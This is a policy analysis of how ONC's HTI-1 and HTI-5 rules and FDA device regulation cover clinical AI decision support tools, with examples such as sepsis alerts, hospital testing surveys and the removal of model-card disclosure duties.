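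ONC also dropped a proposed requirement for detailed documentation of risk management, and another that products support links to reference material, which commenters said had little value. It gave developers more time for nearly every other change in the rule, but kept the deadline for the new criterion because it thought the technology was moving too fast to wait.

### Consultation with the FDA

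HTI-1 made no exception for medical devices. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI* explains that a predictive DSI could be a device, Non-Device CDS or outside the FDA's jurisdiction. ONC described the two agencies' authorities as "separate and distinct", with different purposes and policy objectives. A developer therefore had to work out its obligations under each set of rules.

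ONC wrote that it had worked closely with the FDA on the criterion, including on whether the definition of a predictive DSI should cover devices. It sought alignment with the FDA's September 2022 guidance on decision support, and considered its requirements complementary to the FDA's June 2023 guidance on what device makers should submit about their software before sale. According to Mondaq, the agencies also coordinated on the source attributes to avoid conflict with FDA policy. The FDA's influence is visible in the definition of an evidence-based DSI, which covers tools that "enhance, inform, or influence" decisions and so matches the FDA's account of its third criterion. However, ONC noted that it cited the FDA only to clarify scope.

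The table compares the source attributes for predictive DSIs with the disclosures the FDA recommends in its current guidance under the fourth criterion, on independent review.

| Subject | HTI-1 source attributes | FDA's recommended disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | Intended use, patients and users |
| Inputs | Use of nine kinds of demographic, social and health status information | Input data, why they are relevant, and how to obtain them |
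| Method | Type of output only | General approach, such as machine learning |
| Training data | Who was included, representativeness, relevance to the setting | Whether the data represent local patients and were separate from validation data |
| Performance | Validity and fairness in internal, external and local data | Results of clinical validation, including patient groups with untested or variable performance |
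| Upkeep | Monitoring and updates | Not listed |
| Individual patient | Not listed | Known limits, such as missing inputs |

The lists overlap most on purpose, training data and performance, so a developer could reuse much of the same material.

ONC's account of its coordination with the FDA does not present the attributes as a way to meet the fourth criterion. They would probably help, because they cover much of what the FDA wants professionals to know about a model in general, but they would rarely be enough. The mammography tool in the FDA's example did not meet the criterion partly because professionals could not tell what had driven its recommendation, and even a complete set of HTI-1 attributes might not show this. The criterion also concerns the professional who receives the recommendation, who might not have had access to the attributes under HTI-1.

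### The objection that ONC regulated devices twice

Commenters complained of duplicate federal requirements and asked ONC to exclude AI devices that the FDA had already authorised. One also asked ONC to exclude third-party software that qualified as Non-Device CDS and to apply the rule only to technology that certified developers had built themselves. According to Akin Gump's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation Finalizing Extensive Requirements for Predictive Decision Support* (2024), the final rule appears to subject some AI software to requirements on top of FDA regulation.

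ONC refused to exclude either group. It argued that whether a tool is a predictive DSI should not depend on who made it, and that users of both devices and Non-Device CDS would benefit from the information. It also expected the extra work to be modest, because the maker of an authorised device would have "ready access to much of the information" and could use substantially similar material to meet both agencies' requirements.

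The "supplied by" limit probably did more to answer the objection than these arguments did. A device maker with no certified product had no direct duties under HTI-1, although a health records company that bundled its device would have needed information from the device maker. The double burden fell mainly on certified developers that supplied a device as part of their product. For them, ONC's argument is reasonable for information about intended use and clinical performance, which an FDA submission would normally cover, but less reasonable for funding sources or measures of fairness. A developer whose tool was under FDA enforcement discretion might have had no submission to reuse, but it also did not face two sets of enforced requirements.

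## Which clinical AI tools are covered by both agencies, one or neither

FDA coverage depends mainly on a tool's purpose, while ONC coverage under HTI-1 depended mainly on who supplied the tool. The table applies both tests to seven common tools. "Full duties" means the 31 source attributes and intervention risk management, which remain in force until HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026.

| Tool | FDA status now | ONC duties under HTI-1 | ONC duties after HTI-5 |
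|---|---|---|---|
| Image reader linked to the records system | Device | Full duties if the records company supplied it; otherwise only fields for attributes | No disclosure or risk duties |
| Sepsis alert supplied by the records company | Device, with no enforcement discretion | Full duties if trained on patient data | No disclosure or risk duties |
| Readmission score | Unclear; depends on its purpose and how far doctors can review it | Full duties if the records company supplied it | No disclosure or risk duties |
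| Rule-based drug-interaction alert | Usually Non-Device CDS | 13 attributes if supplied as an evidence-based DSI | Apparently no disclosure duties |
| Hospital's own model | Depends on function; FDA review is unlikely in practice | Only fields for attributes | No disclosure or risk duties |
| Stand-alone chatbot for clinicians | Depends on its intended use and answers | None | None |
| Symptom checker for patients | Can't be Non-Device CDS; simple ones are under enforcement discretion | None if sold separately | None |

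Only the image reader and the sepsis alert clearly fall under both agencies, and the image reader does so only if a health records company supplies it.

Several of the FDA entries are judgments. For example, a readmission score predicts an event, not a disease, and the FDA has given no example that settles its status. It looks like administrative support if the maker offers it for deciding which patients get a follow-up call, but it has to meet the four criteria for decision support if the maker offers it for choosing treatment.

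A model that a hospital develops itself can meet the device definition, since the definition does not depend on who wrote the software. Federal law exempts licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for use in their own practice, but it is unclear how far that exemption applies to a hospital system with dozens of sites. The FDA's review process is also designed around products that are sold.

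Chatbots are the hardest tools to place because their output changes with the question. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (npj Digital Medicine), tested GPT-4 and Llama-3 on preventive care and emergency scenarios, with the FDA's criteria for non-device software included in the prompts. The models mostly kept within the criteria on preventive care, but in emergencies they often named a specific diagnosis or treatment. Both models are now old and the study applied the FDA's 2022 guidance, but advice in an emergency would still count as a device function under the 2026 version. The legal test is what the maker intends, and a company can disclaim medical use, so the finding does not make every chatbot a device.

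### One alert with FDA review and one without

In April 2024 the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which combines laboratory results, vital signs and other patient data into a score for the risk of sepsis within 24 hours. Prenosis had to give the FDA clinical evidence that the score worked. It must also report injuries and get the agency's agreement for major changes.

A health records company might train its own model to alert staff to sepsis, include it in its certified product and never approach the FDA. Under the FDA's guidance, the alert is a device. But the guidance doesn't bind the company, which can argue that a nurse is able to check the vital signs behind the warning and that the alert therefore meets the statutory criteria for software that isn't a device. Unless the FDA challenges that argument, the alert stays in use with no outside review of its accuracy.

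HTI-1 partly compensated for this by requiring the records company to describe its training data, report how the model performed in its own tests, and analyse the model's risks. A hospital that bought the ImmunoScore directly from Prenosis had no right to this information under ONC's rule, but the FDA had examined the product.

HTI-5 does not change the authorised product's FDA obligations, but it removes the only federal disclosure duties the records company was carrying out for its unreviewed alert, which already received less scrutiny.

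The best-known example of what can go wrong is the sepsis model from Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records systems. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported its performance in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 7% of the stays. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it generated alerts in 18% of all stays. Its area under the curve, which is the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63. Chance would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

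Epic disputed the findings, and one health system's results may not hold elsewhere. But the company overhauled the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use, the news site STAT reported that October. The 2021 figures therefore describe an old version. Independent researchers found the problem years after hospitals had begun using the model. No federal rule had required anyone to run that test, and HTI-1 would not have required it either.

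### How many hospitals test their models

*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed responses from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from their electronic health record vendor. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias.

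ONC's analysis of the association's 2024 survey found that 71% of hospitals used predictive models. Testing had increased, with roughly four in five of those hospitals evaluating accuracy and three in four evaluating bias. This is encouraging, but hospitals were reporting their own practices, and a "yes" could mean a thorough study or a quick check of a few models. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive models, and the 2023 data suggest that hospitals with fewer resources also tested less.

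Most hospitals that use predictive models get them from their electronic health record vendor, so HTI-1 still covered a large part of the market even though it applied only to tools "supplied by" certified developers.

Evidence about harm is much harder to find. In its 2024 report to Congress on software excluded from the device definition, the FDA found more benefits than risks, as it had in 2022. The agency relied partly on comments sent to a public docket that was open for a month. Makers of excluded software don't have to report injuries, so the finding is only weak evidence that such software is safe.

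### What HTI-5 removes

ONC proposed HTI-5 in December 2025 and released the final rule on 26 October 2026. The decision support criterion survives in a shorter form. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the parts that go:

- paragraphs (b)(11)(iv) and (v), on the source attributes and users' access to them
- paragraph (b)(11)(vi), on intervention risk management
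- section 170.402(b)(4), which required developers to keep the attributes and risk practices up to date

Paragraphs (i) to (iii) are not on that list. They cover when decision support appears in the product, how a hospital configures it and who can switch it on. A certified product will therefore still have to support predictive tools, but its developer will no longer have to explain them. Paragraph (iv) also contained the 13 attributes for evidence-based DSIs, so removing all of it would end those too, although published accounts of HTI-5 discuss only the attributes for predictive DSIs.

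The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amending instructions that follow on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by GAO, Congress's audit office. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post on the final rule, gives 28 December as the date for both the attributes and the risk management duties.

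ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed 14. Covington had noted that the proposal would cut the privacy and security criteria, but Pennic reports that the final rule keeps the basic requirements in that area. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health records companies, welcomed the changes ONC made and its decision to drop some proposals the association had opposed. ONC still kept its plan to remove the model cards, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed their removal.

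### ONC's reasons and the objections

ONC mainly argued that clinicians did not use the attributes. It wrote in the proposal that there was "no publicly available evidence indicating a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. It added that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background. In a related passage quoted by the trade news site Healthcare Dive, ONC found no public evidence that the requirements had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data.

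The lack of evidence is real, but it is a weaker argument than it sounds because it would have been much the same if the attributes had been useful. The duties began in January 2025, and ONC proposed to end them that December. HTI-1 did not require anyone to count how often users opened the attributes, and researchers had less than a year to study the effect on care and publish the results.

ONC is probably right about clinicians, since a nurse responding to an alarm will not stop to read about external validation. The main objection is that the attributes were mainly meant for other readers. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an opinion essay in The Regulatory Review by the company founder Michael Craige, argues that they were for purchasing officers, compliance staff and quality committees, who needed a standard set of facts to compare products and check them later. Some public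 commenters made the same point, and Nonalgorithmic agrees.

The California Department of Justice (2026) offers some evidence that hospitals want this information. In 2022 it began an inquiry into how hospitals handle racial and ethnic disparities when they use commercial decision tools. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased and had little insight into its modelling because the vendor treated the details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but reported no test of whether this reduced bias. The department also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important.

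Neither source shows that hospital committees used the HTI-1 attributes. The inquiry began before the rule existed, and members of a coalition that promotes model cards are likely to favour transparency. But both sources suggest that hospitals could not easily get the information by asking for it.

ONC also cited cost, arguing that compliance discouraged investment. HHS estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion, which Pennic puts at $108.1 million a year. The total covers all the changes to certification, so it is little help in estimating the cost of the model cards alone. It also leaves out what hospitals may spend to collect the same facts themselves.

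Certified developers had a fairer complaint about competition. According to the California letter, they told ONC it was "unacceptable" that other technology companies with similar products did not have the same duties. HTI-1 did create this difference, and ONC has removed it by relieving certified developers of the duties rather than extending them to competitors. California calls this a "lowest common denominator" approach, but it is doubtful that ONC has power over companies outside its certification program.

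### Does the FDA's authority reach these tools?

Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC's remaining reason is that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. This is largely true for image-reading software, which the FDA treats as a device and normally reviews before sale.

For the records company's sepsis alert, the argument is correct only in theory. The FDA claims authority over the alert, but that authority protects patients only if the agency uses it. The agency has chosen not to use its authority over some other tools, such as the long-range cardiovascular risk scores now under enforcement discretion. A hospital that gets one of these scores with its records system has neither an FDA review nor a model card to rely on.

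The FDA has limited power over tools outside the device definition. It can regulate a predictive tool that qualifies as Non-Device CDS only by bringing it back under the statute's special procedures or by finding that it belongs in class III. It has even less power over administrative tools, because it cannot use those procedures to bring them back. The California letter describes a model at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book their slots. The clinics double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often than others. HTI-1 would have covered such a model if a records company had supplied it, but the FDA has no role unless the maker offers the model for a medical purpose.

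Even when the FDA reviews a tool, hospitals may learn less about it than they did from HTI-1's attributes. Most devices with AI reach the market through clearance, for which the maker files a public summary. Craige's essay cites a 2025 analysis that found most of these summaries lacked details of study design, sample size and patient demographics. It also points out that the FDA's process was not designed to track changes in a model's performance after sale, which HTI-1's attributes on monitoring and updates addressed.

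The tools ONC has left to the FDA include some that the FDA reviews, some that it could review but usually doesn't, and some that Congress excluded from its authority. ONC could still justify removing its requirements by citing cost or lack of use, but the FDA's authority does not cover all the affected tools.

### What still applies

The nondiscrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210, implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. HHS adopted it in 2024, and it was still in force when ONC relied on it in October 2026. It applies to organisations that receive federal health funding, including nearly all hospitals. They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care decision support tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

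This duty falls on the hospital, not the developer. HTI-1 helped hospitals meet it by requiring the attributes to show whether a model used race, sex or date of birth. California argues that compliance will now be much harder. The rule that imposes this duty does not require a tool to be accurate, so a sepsis model that performs equally badly for everyone would not violate it.

It may also miss some biased tools at the first step. A 2019 study in Science examined an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted health costs as a stand-in for medical need and did not use race as an input. It underestimated how ill Black patients were because they had less access to care and so lower costs. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a tool, but a hospital that searched only for models that use race as an input would not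 find it.

Hospitals can write the old requirements into their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to demand the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every model update, and to monitor performance themselves. A large academic system can probably insist on this, but a rural hospital that depends on one records company for almost everything has much less bargaining power. Records companies have already written attributes for their existing tools, so supplying them on request should take little work at first. But if the companies have no duty to update the attributes, they will gradually go out of date.

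State law adds some protection, mostly after the fact. California's attorney general advised in 2025 that existing state law could apply to using AI to draft patient notes that contain misleading information, or to double-booking based on a prediction that a patient is the "type of person" to miss appointments. Texas's attorney general settled with a health AI company in 2024 over false claims to providers about its products. States can use such laws to punish misleading statements about a model, but the laws don't generally require developers to publish how they tested it.

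### Coordination since December 2025

On 19 December 2025, shortly before the HTI-5 proposal appeared in the Federal Register, ONC released a request for information on behalf of HHS, as Franco and Pitman (2026) report in *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot*. ONC asked how the department could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that by June, HHS leaders had learned from the answers that the health sector wanted the department to coordinate its AI strategy across its agencies, support hospitals with governance, and help them evaluate tools.

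ONC cited the FDA's responsibility for algorithms as a reason to withdraw its own requirements, and the two agencies do not appear to have issued a joint policy on decision support. The result is a rough division of labour that is looser than their consultation over HTI-1 and leaves hospitals without the help they had asked for in evaluating tools.

Another ONC rule, HTI-6, is under discussion. Federal News Network's *Agencies continue making decisions that will shape how federal programs operate* (2026), tagged both HTI-5 and HTI-6, quotes ONC's Michael Lipinski on care coordination and on giving patients control of their data. Both topics fit ONC's plan in HTI-5 to rebuild certification around FHIR, a standard that lets separate programs exchange health records. ONC wants FHIR connections to support AI systems and to let software do more than read a record. If ONC succeeds, hospitals will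 find it easier to connect outside AI tools to their records systems, including tools that HTI-1's full duties never covered.
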